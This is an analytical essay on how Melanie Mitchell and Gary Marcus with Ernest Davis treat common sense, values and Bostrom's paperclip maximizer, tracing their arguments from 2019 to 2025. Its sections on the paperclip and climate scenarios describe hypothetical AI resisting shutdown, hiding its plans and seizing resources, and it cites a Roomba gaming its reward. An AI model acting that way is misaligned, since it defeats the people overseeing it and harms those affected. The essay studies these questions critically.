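# Common sense, values and literal goals in two 2019 books on AI: Melanie Mitchell, and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis

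## The two books and the worry about literal goals

Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* are books on artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers, published within weeks of each other in 2019. The three authors reached much the same conclusion about the machines of the day. Each machine did one kind of task, often very well, but failed in ways that no person would because it lacked the common sense to understand the world that the task came from.

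Mitchell, Marcus and Davis also touch on a worry about literal goals. A machine far more capable than any that existed in 2019 might carry out an instruction literally, in a way that the person who gave it plainly never intended. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything on earth, including people, to make them. Readers often credit Mitchell, Marcus and Davis with the answer that a machine with real common sense would know not to do this.

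### The authors and their main argument

Mitchell was a professor of computer science at Portland State University and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute when she wrote her book. Farrar, Straus and Giroux published it in October 2019, and it has 336 pages according to Library Journal's notice of *Artificial Intelligence*. Penguin's e-book edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is dated 3 October. In his blog review *Artificial Intelligence*, Warne (2020) goes through the book part by part: the history of the field since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, then image recognition, game-playing and language, and finally a few chapters on what real understanding would require.

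Mitchell's main message is that people overrate progress in AI and underrate their own intelligence. She calls present systems brittle, meaning that they make errors when their input differs too much from their training examples. Both points appear in passages that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, retells her example of a graduate student who seemed to have trained a network to pick out photographs of animals. The network was actually detecting blurry backgrounds, which animal photographs tend to have because photographers focus on the animal.

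Warne retells others. Researchers altered a picture of a school bus so slightly that no person could see the difference, and an image classifier labelled it an ostrich. AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could play Go and nothing else. The best program on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word like "it" refers to, got 61% right, where guessing between two answers gives about half. (Language models have since left that figure far behind, so the book is in this respect a record of its year.)

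Marcus came to AI from psychology and neuroscience, which he taught at New York University. He sold a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber in 2016. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university who specializes in commonsense reasoning, the branch of AI that tries to give machines everyday knowledge. Marcus and Davis say on the page for their book that they began collaborating in 2012. Pantheon published *Rebooting AI* on 10 September 2019, and a Vintage edition followed in August 2020, according to Leigh Bureau's *Rebooting AI* (2019).

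Four days before their book came out, Marcus and Davis (2019) previewed its argument in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a New York Times article. They had asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer. None of the first ten results had the answer, though anyone can work it out from when Washington lived and when computers were invented. They also wrote that no existing machine could look at a cheese grater and see how its shape serves its purpose, as a young child can on first seeing one. They blamed the dominant method, deep learning, in which engineers train a large network of simple units to pick up statistical patterns in data. They argued that more data and better pattern-finding would not fix the problem, and that machines needed a grasp of time, space and causality built in from the start.

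Both books, though, are mainly about the limits of present machines, with only a few pages on far more capable ones. Mitchell puts superintelligence, Bostrom's term for a mind much better than the best human minds in practically every field, "far down the list" of near-term worries. She worries more that people will give too much autonomy to systems whose weaknesses they do not know, and most of her thoughts on the future of AI come in ten questions and answers at the end. Marcus and Davis dismiss the paperclip scenario in one paragraph of their article. In their book, they write that their biggest fear is instead that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp" (quoted in Prometheus Root's online summary, *Rebooting AI*).

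The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust* includes an excerpt from Marcus and Davis's book on how to make AI trustworthy. The excerpt deals mostly with ordinary engineering, such as safety margins, backup systems, fail-safes and maintenance. Marcus and Davis discuss machines that might spiral out of control only at the end, where they call for great care over robots that can design and build other robots. Readers have only a handful of sentences from which to judge Mitchell's, Marcus's and Davis's views on superintelligence, so small differences in wording matter a good deal.

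### The paperclip maximizer

Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, dates the thought experiment to 2003. Bostrom's machine, usually known as the paperclip maximizer, is superintelligent, and its makers have given it the seemingly harmless goal of making paperclips. It eventually turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. The story is powerful because so little has to go wrong for this to happen.

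Someone tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. That person assumes many limits that nobody would bother to write down, such as stopping when the shop has enough, buying the wire rather than stealing it, and not hurting anyone. The goal includes none of these limits. One more paperclip always counts as an improvement and nothing else counts, so the machine has never made enough and no loss could outweigh another paperclip.

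The harm also depends on the machine's ability. A weak machine with the same goal uses up its tray of wire and stops, so the missing limits do no harm. A superintelligent machine can get more wire by earning or stealing money, building factories, and mining the ground under cities. Since every clip takes matter and energy, sooner or later it has a use for farmland, houses and human bodies. People would try to turn it off, but it can't make clips when it is off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop them. Wolchover reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects the same of any capable machine with a fixed goal. The machine never hates anyone or breaks down, and if the order is only the words, it hasn't misread the order either.

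Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* also came out in 2019, gives a variant with a nobler goal. He asks what would happen if a superintelligent climate system, given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, chose to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell criticizes this example in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, an essay partly adapted from her book. Russell argues that nobody can write a complete list of goals, exceptions and caveats and weight each one properly, so any machine that pursues a fixed list with enough ability will harm something the list left out.

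The problem also has a mild everyday form. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Wolchover that people asked what they want from a self-driving car say it should avoid collisions. A car that has only this goal drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has been stuck behind such cars in San Francisco when they stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind.

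The worry appears in stories much older than computers. In the Greek legend, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets his wish, and then cannot eat. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a magician's pupil enchants a broom to fetch water but forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and then two brooms fetch water. Wolchover uses the example of the genie in the bottle, who grants a careless wish exactly as it was phrased. Marcus and Davis's account is closest to Goethe's poem. In their retelling of Bostrom's story, the trouble is that the machine "doesn't know when to stop".

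### What the authors mean by common sense

In *AI's hardest problem?*, an article adapted from their book, Marcus and Davis define common sense as knowledge that is commonly held, the basic sort that we expect ordinary people to have. One of their examples is that objects don't disappear when you cover them with a blanket. In an earlier survey of the field, Davis and Marcus (2015) asked whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. They chose questions that look silly because people answer them without noticing that they are using any knowledge.

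Mitchell divides such knowledge into kinds, including intuitive physics (a dropped object falls, and may bounce or break) and intuitive biology. Her example of intuitive biology, as Warne reports it, is that a dog can move on its own but a stroller can't. She also includes the ability to use this knowledge in unfamiliar situations. *Snowmen can’t walk* (2021), The Next Web's reprint of an essay she wrote for Aeon, gives the example of a driver who slows down when a ball bounces into the road, because a child may be running after it. The driver can't see a child, but uses knowledge of balls, children, and what children want to infer that one may be nearby.

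From here on, common sense means everyday knowledge of how objects, people, causes and intentions work, and the ability to use that knowledge in new situations. This definition combines the two accounts. Much of this knowledge is never written down, which is one reason engineers have found it so hard to give to machines. Marcus and Davis describe several attempts. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that has collected facts from web pages since 2011, had recently recorded that a certain Dorset hotel is a place to ski. ConceptNet, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project, asked volunteers for facts instead, but they tended to offer trivia about things like the platypus rather than the basic facts a machine needs, such as that dead things never come back to life.

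Marcus and Davis rightly include "People don't like losing their money" in their list of commonsense facts. This is knowledge about what people want. A pickpocket has it too, and could hardly work without it, since he uses it to predict that his victims will guard their wallets and chase him if they notice. He differs from an honest person in his values, meaning what he acts to bring about or avoid, rather than in his knowledge of what other people want.

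### Three questions and two views

Saying that a machine with common sense would "know better" than to turn the world into paperclips is therefore a claim about both what the machine would know and how it would behave. The two seldom need separating for a person of ordinary decency, but they do for an imagined machine, and the claim then divides into three questions.

1. Would the machine know what was meant? Faced with the order to make paperclips, would it grasp that its owner wants a reasonable number of them and wants to stay alive?
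2. Would it act on that knowledge? Having grasped what the owner wants, would it hold back for that reason?
3. Does the second come free with the first? If engineers succeed in giving a machine the knowledge, do they get the conduct as well, or is that a further piece of work?

The old stories already differ on the first two, usually called understanding (correctly predicting what people want) and caring (being moved to act on it). Goethe's broom floods the house because it doesn't know why anybody wants water, so more common sense might have helped it. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god Bacchus has enough common sense to see that the gift will do harm, and he is sorry that the king did not ask for something better. He grants it anyway, and Midas goes hungry.

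The package view is that human-level common sense, or general intelligence, brings sensible values with it, so the answer to the third question is yes. People who hold this view think the paperclip maximizer is incoherent, because a machine intelligent enough to conquer the world would understand what an order for paperclips is for. People who hold the two-step view answer no. They think a machine needs common sense first, because a rule about harm is useless to a machine that cannot tell what harm is, and that its makers must then build in values or rules.

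The two views are easy to confuse because both imply that common sense is necessary and that today's pattern-finding systems can't be trusted with open-ended instructions. They differ over what will remain to be done once engineers have given machines common sense. If the package view is right, the danger of literal goals shrinks as machines come to understand more. If the two-step view is right, a machine with full common sense and nothing else is unfinished, and possibly more dangerous than one without it, because it also understands where the off switch is and who is likely to use it.

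Judging by their remarks on rules, Marcus and Davis seem close to the two-step view. McLaughlin (2019), reviewing *Rebooting AI*, finds the same order in the book, with the concepts of time, space and causality first and then general instructions, such as that a robot may not injure a human being. Bostrom rejects the package view altogether, since under his orthogonality thesis nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Of the three authors, Mitchell comes closest to holding the package view, which she sets out in her essay against Bostrom and Russell.

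## Mitchell: values as part of general intelligence

Mitchell's essay against Bostrom and Russell ran in The New York Times on 31 October 2019, within weeks of her book. She states the package view more strongly in the essay than in the book.

### Ethics and fear in the book

Mitchell discusses morality in chapter 7, "On Trustworthy and Ethical AI". The chapter follows three on how machines learn to recognize images, so she raises ethics as a question about the kind of program that people already use. On machine morality, she cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Wiener had Russell's worry nearly sixty years earlier, and he assumed that people can put purposes into machines. In her essay, Mitchell doubts that they could do so with a generally intelligent one.

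Another posted passage, from the Spanish edition, reports a common opinion that AI systems cannot be trusted to act on their own in complicated real situations until they have human common sense. If so, common sense is necessary for trustworthy machines, and presumably for moral ones too. Both the package view and the two-step view accept this. To support the package view, Mitchell needs the further claim that a machine with enough understanding will also have the right values. Without that claim, the book's material on ethics fits the two-step view at least as well.

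At the end of the book, Mitchell asks how frightened people should be of AI. According to a review in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, she answers that fear is natural in anyone who has watched the films and read the novels, but that those are fiction. She doesn't expect superintelligence any time soon. Her answer is about timing, so someone could accept it and still think that a superintelligent machine, if one ever came, would kill everybody. The reviewer finds her too carefree even about the near term, because a stupid machine can also be dangerous. Mitchell would probably agree with that, since she quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the real trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and already run the world.

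Neither the passages on Goodreads nor Ny Tid's review mentions the paperclip maximizer. Mitchell discusses it by name in a 2021 paper, and people who credit the 2019 book with an answer to it may be attributing the paper's argument to the book.

The book contains an early form of Mitchell's later argument. According to a line on Goodreads, which may be a quotation from someone else, general intelligence depends on the integration between abilities and not on how many there are. A person who can drive, talk and cook uses what she knows from each in doing the others, which three separate programs can't do. The line covers only abilities, but in the essay Mitchell adds desires and emotions, and the package view depends on that addition.

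### The argument of the essay

The essay answers an opinion piece that Russell published in the same newspaper on 8 October. Mitchell thinks that Russell, Bostrom and like-minded writers, whom she nicknames the "superintelligentsia", share a picture of the superhuman machine. It would quickly read every existing book and document and use logic to make itself even smarter. It would have no emotions or irrational biases and never need sleep. It would also keep the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, so its makers could still give it any goal they liked. She finds this picture inconsistent because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom and social skills, yet the machine in Russell's example lacks humanlike common sense.

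Mitchell writes that the parts of human intelligence are closely bound together, so that it would be hard to detach a person's desires, emotions or sense of being an independent self from the rest. She argues that this is because general intelligence evolved in large part so that people could function as a social group. Emotions and "irrational" biases, which may look like defects, may be what makes people generally intelligent social beings rather than narrow savants.

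Mitchell then applies this point to machines. She expects a generally intelligent AI to take many decades, if not centuries. If anyone does build one, she writes, its objectives "will not be easily 'inserted' or 'aligned'". They will develop along with its other qualities, because it will be embedded in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues them, and she says general intelligence cannot exist without these.

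Mitchell names common sense and values separately in that list, so she treats them as distinct parts of general intelligence. Her view therefore differs slightly from its popular version, in which a machine with common sense would know better than to turn the world into paperclips. On her account, a machine with everyday knowledge but no values would not be generally intelligent, and she offers no assurance about how it would behave.

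Mitchell hedges her premise more than her conclusion. She says it "seems likely" that many supposed human deficiencies are inseparable from general intelligence, and "possible" that they are what makes it general. She writes "I can't prove it", but believes that general intelligence can't be separated from these deficiencies, in people or in machines that operate in the human world. She doesn't qualify her claim that general intelligence can't exist without values, although it can't be more certain than the belief it rests on.

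The weakest step in the argument is the inference from people to machines. Humans are the only generally intelligent creatures we have studied, and evolution may have joined their faculties for reasons that don't apply to engineers. A bird's flight is part of one system with its feathers, hunger and urge to migrate, but engineers built aircraft that fly without any of these. They may not be able to separate the parts of intelligence in the same way, but the connections between those parts in people are only modest evidence about what engineers could build.

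If Mitchell is right to doubt that people could insert objectives into a superintelligent machine, Bostrom's scenario can't begin as he tells it, because nobody could give the machine the bare goal of making paperclips. But nobody could give it a good goal either, so its makers would depend on how it turned out, as parents do. Mitchell finds this reassuring because she expects human society to shape the machine. Her argument would not cover a machine that became highly capable without living among people, though she may be right that no such machine is possible.

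### Could a thinking computer add fast?

Mitchell's remaining support comes from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who was her mentor. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Even the simplest computer adds faster than any person, but Hofstadter was distinguishing a computer's circuits from the thinking program that runs on them. A person's neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but the person can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill, because the level at which people think has no access to the neurons. Hofstadter considered this lucky, because anyone who could get at the neurons doing the thinking would end up "addle-brained". He saw no reason why an intelligent program should be different. Its circuits would add fast, but the program would still have to work out a sum as a person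 does.

Mitchell uses this against the idea of a mind as general as ours that keeps every mechanical ability of a computer. A mind that general might not be programmable either, since perhaps nobody could write a goal at the level where it has its goals. She doesn't draw that conclusion from Hofstadter, though it would help her case. Even for arithmetic the example is only suggestive, because a thinking machine could use a calculator, as people who can't add fast do.

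Hofstadter had also been wrong about computers before. According to Ny Tid, he once denied that a machine could become world chess champion, and was horrified when he realized his mistake. In a passage from Mitchell's book quoted on Goodreads, he came to fear that intelligence, creativity and perhaps even consciousness were only a "bag of tricks". This would also be a problem for the package view. If general intelligence is a collection of tricks, engineers can build some and leave out others, and they might leave out concern for human beings.

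### Russell's climate system

To remove carbon dioxide by killing everyone, Russell's climate system would have to anticipate resistance, hide what it was doing, and understand governments and armies well enough to defeat them. On Mitchell's account, only a mind that had developed among people could have that kind of understanding, and it would have acquired values along the way that kept it from seeing killing everyone as a solution. A machine without such a history might adopt the plan, but it would lack the general intelligence to carry it out.

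Mitchell was blunter in a podcast interview transcribed in *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021). She said the climate example "seems crazy" to her and that it involves a superintelligent machine without common sense, with no "sense that human life is valuable to humans".

But a machine that planned to kill humans would have to know that human life is valuable to them, since that is why they would fight back. Knowing this fact about humans is understanding. To give up the plan, the machine would also have to care, and Mitchell moves from understanding to caring here without an argument. Russell replies to sceptics more generally in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*.

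Harris, who worries about existential risk himself, put a subtler version of Russell's case to Mitchell. A machine might find a convoluted solution that no person would have thought of, with harms that nobody foresaw, rather than make a mistake as obvious as killing everybody. She said she had not seen this subtlety in Russell, but that it was a good counter-argument to what she was saying. She gave the example of Bitcoin, which brilliant people created to decentralize currency and enhance freedom and privacy. She doubted that they had foreseen the environmental harm from mining it.

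This concedes more than she seems to acknowledge. Bitcoin's creators had common sense, a human upbringing and presumably ordinary human values, and the damage happened anyway. Her remaining objection is to the word superintelligence. She said that machines with no real intelligence already cause accidents like the stock market's flash crash, and that giving such machines autonomy is a much greater threat than a superintelligence.

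Harris also asked about sociopaths, and named Hitler as someone presumably very bright who did not relate to other people as he should. Mitchell, who said she was no expert, rejected the comparison because sociopaths are not devoid of emotions or sociality. She said they grew up as other people do, with "some kind of deficit", and can be fairly intelligent, function very well in society and cause great damage. This is consistent with her claim that general intelligence requires a social upbringing. But it also means that a social upbringing can produce an intelligent adult without ordinary concern for others, whereas the package view needs upbringing to instill that concern along with intelligence.

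Mitchell returned to upbringing when she discussed Russell's proposed remedy. As Wolchover describes it, machines should have no objective except to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. Russell and Mitchell both reject writing a fixed goal into a powerful machine, Russell because he thinks it would be dangerous and Mitchell because she doubts it could work. But she finds his learner "strangely passive". Her model is a child, who has autonomy and is not just waiting to imitate its parents. She said machines that understood people well would have to grow up in a society somewhat as children do, and would absorb "their own values and their own objectives".

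A machine with its own objectives may not share ours. Harris asked whether a superintelligent system that people had raised badly could be an existential risk. "It's possible", Mitchell said, although she saw it as very distant and thought that nearer risks should come first. She was more cautious in the interview than Harris's summary of it suggests. He has her arguing that genuinely intelligent systems would probably pick up ethics as a by-product of their development and would therefore probably be safe.

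### Later versions, 2021 to 2025

In the same year, Mitchell (2021) made the argument part of a wider criticism of her field in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, the last being that intelligence is all in the brain. In discussing this fallacy, she criticizes the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and Russell's remark that a general-purpose intelligent system could pursue more or less any objective, such as finding as many digits of pi as possible. She uses the climate system as an example again, and writes that Bostrom and Russell "seem to assume" that a machine could be superintelligent without any basic humanlike common sense.

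Mitchell's new material draws on embodied cognition, a line of research on how thinking depends on perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control cognition are richly linked to those that control sensing and movement. Psychologists and linguists have found that many, if not all, abstract concepts rest on physical models, as the bodily metaphors in everyday speech suggest. These findings give the premise about human integration better support than it had in 2019, but they do little to support the step from humans to machines.

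Mitchell writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our objectives. But psychologists and neuroscientists study minds that exist, and Bostrom's thesis is about minds that could exist. She quotes the thesis in this paper without its qualifications. In the fuller wording, which she quotes in 2022, it holds only "in principle", and for "more or less" any level of intelligence and any goal. A psychologist's finding that rationality is tied to emotions and cultural biases in people doesn't contradict that.

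Her own conclusion is also milder than in the essay. She now writes that it is "not at all clear" that emotions, desires, selfhood and common sense can be separated, and her list of open questions includes how far researchers could disentangle them. She leaves out Hofstadter's question about adding and the claim that general intelligence cannot exist without values. She says more about what common sense requires, from a human infant's basic grasp of space and time to the ability to make analogies, but she doesn't include values. In a footnote, she answers people who ask why machines need humanlike cognition at all by saying that machines will need the same basic knowledge we have if they are to work with us in our world. That is a reason to want humanlike machines, but it leaves open whether someone could build a capable machine of another kind.

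In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell recalls learning to program on a computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When another command failed, DWIM tried to work out what she had intended, and it succeeded surprisingly often. She also tells of a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba began driving backwards. Mitchell accepts that machines carry out goals too literally, but she disputes the conclusion that Bostrom and others draw from this about superintelligence.

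In this essay she comes nearest to the two-step view. Some researchers hope that machines can infer human values by watching what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Mitchell thinks they underestimate how much ethical notions depend on context. People want a truthful assistant, for example, but may also want it to withhold something to protect someone's privacy or safety. She writes that "an essential first step toward teaching machines ethical concepts" is to get them to grasp humanlike concepts at all. This reads like a plan to give machines understanding first and ethics afterwards. But even the second step would only teach ethical concepts, and a machine might understand the concept of kindness very well without being kind.

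Mitchell immediately adds a "more fundamental problem", which is the package view again. From what is known, she thinks it "much more likely" that a generally intelligent system's goals would have to develop through "its own social and cultural upbringing" than that people could easily insert them. Together, the two passages fall somewhere between the package view and the two-step view. Machines need humanlike concepts before they can learn ethics, as in the two-step view, but they get their values from upbringing while their intelligence is still forming, not from an engineer after it is finished. She kept the 2019 conclusion about inserted goals, with "much more likely" in place of "will", and left out the assurance that values would temper the machine. She also argues that researchers can't even define the alignment problem until they know how separable intelligence is from the rest of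 our lives. She therefore doubts her opponents' statement of the danger as well as their remedies.

Nordell (2025) interviewed Mitchell again in June 2025 for *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*. Mitchell was no more alarmed by existential risk than before, and she said that the arguments for it rest on "a house of cards of assumptions". She singled out the assumption that a machine could be superintelligent and yet stand outside society, seeking only to preserve itself and gather resources. Humans, she said, are embedded in their society and culture rather than above them. She also mentioned the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks that AI researchers who describe these risks are really describing the risks of capitalism. Chiang's view may explain why this picture of AI appeals to those researchers, but it isn't evidence that the picture is wrong.

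She also told Nordell that nobody in the 1980s had imagined machines could absorb so much knowledge and so many capacities from language alone. These machines are a test of her condition about upbringing. She calls them passive, since people feed them text from the internet and digitized books, whereas a child experiments by dropping Cheerios off a highchair to see what happens and how people react. By her standard they have not grown up in human society, although nearly everything they learn from is a product of it. In 2021 she had told Harris that enlarging such models would not be enough to produce general intelligence, but that her view would shift if a machine passed a very strict Turing test, with expert judges and hours of questions. If training on text turns out to be enough, general intelligence doesn't need the upbringing that, in her argument, supplies the values.

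Nordell asked what the risk was of expecting intelligence from something with no body and no place in society. Mitchell said that it might be impossible to capture "robust, trustworthy, morally thoughtful intelligence" that way. Her example was the command to do no harm. A vaccination briefly hurts a child, but parents choose it for the child's good, so a machine following the command would have to know when hurting is not harming. She wasn't sure how a machine could learn such subtle concepts without acting in the world. "It might be possible", she said, "but I don’t think we know yet." In 2019 she had written that there could be no general intelligence without values. By 2025 she doubted whether a machine without a body could have morally thoughtful intelligence, which leaves open the possibility of a capable machine that is not morally thoughtful.

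## Marcus and Davis: understanding first, then rules

Marcus and Davis are more hopeful than Mitchell about giving rules to a machine. She doubts that anyone could insert goals into a general intelligence, because its goals would develop along with the rest of it. Marcus and Davis want engineers to first build a machine that understands the world, which they think could then follow instructions that no 2019 system could. *Rebooting AI* has the same order, and its last two chapters are "Common sense, and the path to deep understanding" and "Trust".

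### Paperclips and Asimov in the book

Marcus and Davis come closest to answering Bostrom when they ask whether anyone could build a machine that had "enough of a theory of the world" to turn all the matter in the universe into paperclips and was still "utterly clueless about human values". They clearly expect the answer to be no. getAbstract, a company that summarizes books, quotes the question in its review.

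This is a strong reply to one version of the paperclip story, in which the machine kills people by mistake because it has never learned that they mind being killed. A machine that wants all the iron on earth has to get past owners, police and armies, which requires predicting what people will fight for. Bill Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006 to a story about a machine that covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because its makers taught it to value smiles. According to Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Hibbard found it odd that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could fail to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

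"Clueless", however, describes what a machine doesn't know. Bostrom's machine may know all about human values and use that knowledge to get at the iron. Marcus and Davis's question is therefore about understanding, and it rules out the whole scenario only if we assume that a machine will respect the values it knows about. They may have assumed this, but they give no argument for it in the question.

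Marcus and Davis are more explicit about rules. The example of theirs that McLaughlin gives, that a robot may not injure a human being, is the start of the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. To follow this rule, a robot would first need to understand time, space and causality. For example, if it is about to shut a car door while a passenger's hand is on the frame, it has to know where the hand is, that the door will arrive before the hand has moved, and that a door closing on a hand injures it. A system that has only learned which pictures people label "injury" might recognize the injury only after it happens.

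The rest of the law is harder to apply. According to Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, it continues "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The robot then also has to work out what will happen if it does nothing, for example when a toddler reaches for the handle of a saucepan. Asimov also ranked his laws, so a robot must obey orders except where obeying would break the law against harm. If such a robot were ordered to make as many paperclips as possible, it would stop when making the next clip required hurting somebody. It would use common sense to foresee the harm, but it would stop because its makers had ranked the law about harm above the law about orders. A robot with the same common sense and the opposite ranking would carry on.

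According to InfoQ's *Book Review*, Marcus and Davis think a safe and trustworthy AI requires "good engineering, common sense knowledge, human values, and regulation". Listing common sense and human values separately suggests that the first doesn't bring the second with it. The list is a reviewer's summary, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Marcus and Davis say about the First Law. Their publisher, Penguin Random House, is less careful. Its description of the book promises that by giving machines common sense and deep understanding we can create an AI we can trust, and that we won't need to worry about machine overlords "if we are wise along the way". Someone who knew the book only from this description could easily come away with the package view.

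According to Shortform's summary, their engineering advice also includes adapting program verification, which checks that a program's outputs match expectations, for use in AI. This would help with a household robot that drops things, but less with literal goals. If programmers specify a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, it meets its specification by doing exactly that. Somebody would first have to write everything it must not do into the specification, and Russell argues that nobody can complete that list.

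Marcus and Davis could be brief about all this because they thought the danger remote. *Rebooting AI* came out on the day Marcus spoke at a New York technology event, and the event's hosts quote a favourite passage from the book in *Should we be worried about the prospect of AI superintelligence taking over the world?* Robots still struggled to turn doorknobs, Marcus and Davis wrote, and Teslas on Autopilot kept running into parked emergency vehicles. They compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done more good. The comparison now looks dated. Prometheus Root, looking back at the book from 2026, points out that driverless taxis operate in several cities. In any case, the argument was about when to worry, since traffic accidents did eventually become a problem.

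### Marcus: the genie and the committee

Marcus had taken literal goals more seriously in "Moral Machines", a 2012 article in The New Yorker that Loosemore quotes. He imagined an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure, which might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Marcus thought that almost any easy solution would lead to another version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, or to a genie that has given us "what we’ve asked for, rather than what we truly desire".

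Unlike the paperclip machine, this computer has a goal that is already about people. To pursue it, the computer must know a good deal about them, including how dopamine acts on the brain, and it could easily know that most of them would hate to spend their lives on a drip. But it has no reason to count that objection, because its makers told it to count pleasure. More knowledge would only help it get the dose right. Marcus blames the goal here, whereas in the book's question about paperclips he and Davis find the machine's ignorance hard to believe.

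Marcus explained what he meant by common sense in October 2019, a few weeks after *Rebooting AI* came out, in an interview with the computer scientist Lex Fridman (*Gary Marcus*, Lex Fridman Podcast). It includes physical knowledge, such as how keys fit into locks, and psychological knowledge, such as that people drink because they are thirsty. Marcus thought that machines might become good at physical reasoning long before they were good at psychological reasoning. A robot can pick up a bottle, try a cap on it and see whether the cap falls off, but no ethics board would let it pinch people in different ways to learn how they respond to pain. People also guess how someone else will react by asking how they themselves would, and robots don't have that intuition.

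This weakens the book's question about paperclips. Marcus told Fridman that intelligence has many facets, though people write about it as a single number, and that machines already have some facets and lack others. If he is right, engineers might well build a machine with an excellent theory of metals and factories and a poor theory of people before they built one that was good at both. That machine would understand fairly little about human values. It probably couldn't defeat an army, which takes some psychology, but it could do a lot of damage where nobody was watching.

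Fridman suggested that psychological knowledge might be the easier kind to get, since Facebook can observe and even manipulate what people do. Marcus partly agreed. He said that Facebook has a really good idea of how to addict people to things, and that he isn't very comfortable with some of the ways it exploits this. He was describing a company that knows what draws people in and uses that knowledge for another purpose, though this example proves nothing about machines with common sense.

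Marcus told Fridman that alignment is impossible without a concept of harm, which in his scheme comes from the machine's common sense. He wanted a committee, not the machine, to choose the rules, and programmers to translate them into code. This is the two-step view, stated more plainly than in the book. Marcus offers least on the programmers' part of the work. A machine could store and understand the sentence "don't harm people" and be no safer until programmers made its choices depend on it.

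### Davis on why ethics should be easy

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) goes further into the problem than Marcus or Davis does elsewhere. It reviews Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Davis thanks Marcus, among others, for feedback. Davis calls Bostrom's opening chapters, on how superintelligence might arrive, the best survey of the subject he has seen, but he objects to most of what follows.

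Some of Davis's objections are about power. He thinks that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, assumes that more of it always brings correspondingly more power, and ends up with a virtually omnipotent machine. Davis writes that making a machine ten times faster only saves time, since a slower one could do the same things if you waited. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers Bostrom describes, argues that saving time is exactly the worry. A machine that thought a million times faster than human scientists could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. MIRI seems right about this, but Davis could concede the point about speed and keep his view of ethics.

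Bostrom argued that a programmer who wants a machine to have moral goals must define the moral terms, ultimately in basic machine operations and memory addresses. Davis compares this to the 1960s argument that a computer could never be intelligent because all it does is manipulate registers. He also notes that Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with computer vision, a central problem of AI that Bostrom assumes somebody will solve on the way to superintelligence. Davis sees no reason to think that researchers who can solve vision will fail at ethics.

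Davis considers an understanding of current human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and would need it even more to be the master manipulator that Bostrom describes, because anyone who seems completely amoral has trouble manipulating people. Davis finds some truth in the idea, from *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand the moral standards of the people you are dealing with is a strategic weakness.

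Once a machine understands human morality, Davis finds it "hard to see" what technical obstacle would remain to "getting it to follow that morality". He therefore assumes that somebody will still have to make the machine moral, though he expects the work to be easy. Understanding morality would not be enough to make it moral, since his manipulator understands morality and uses that understanding against people.

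Near the end of the 2014 review, Davis conceded that somebody foolish or malicious could build a superintelligence that had "no moral sense" and controlled its own off switch, which would be impossible on the package view. He took the possibility seriously enough to say that he wouldn't object to restrictions that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, like the guidelines on recombinant DNA that biologists drew up at Asilomar. He added that such restrictions wouldn't need to affect any actual research in the foreseeable future.

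### The admirable dead

Davis also proposes a way to install a minimum of ethics. The machine's makers choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies the machine has read on the web. They then instruct it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He thinks this would be enough to keep a superintelligence from exterminating or enslaving us, but he doesn't recommend it for everyday decisions or as a contribution to moral philosophy.

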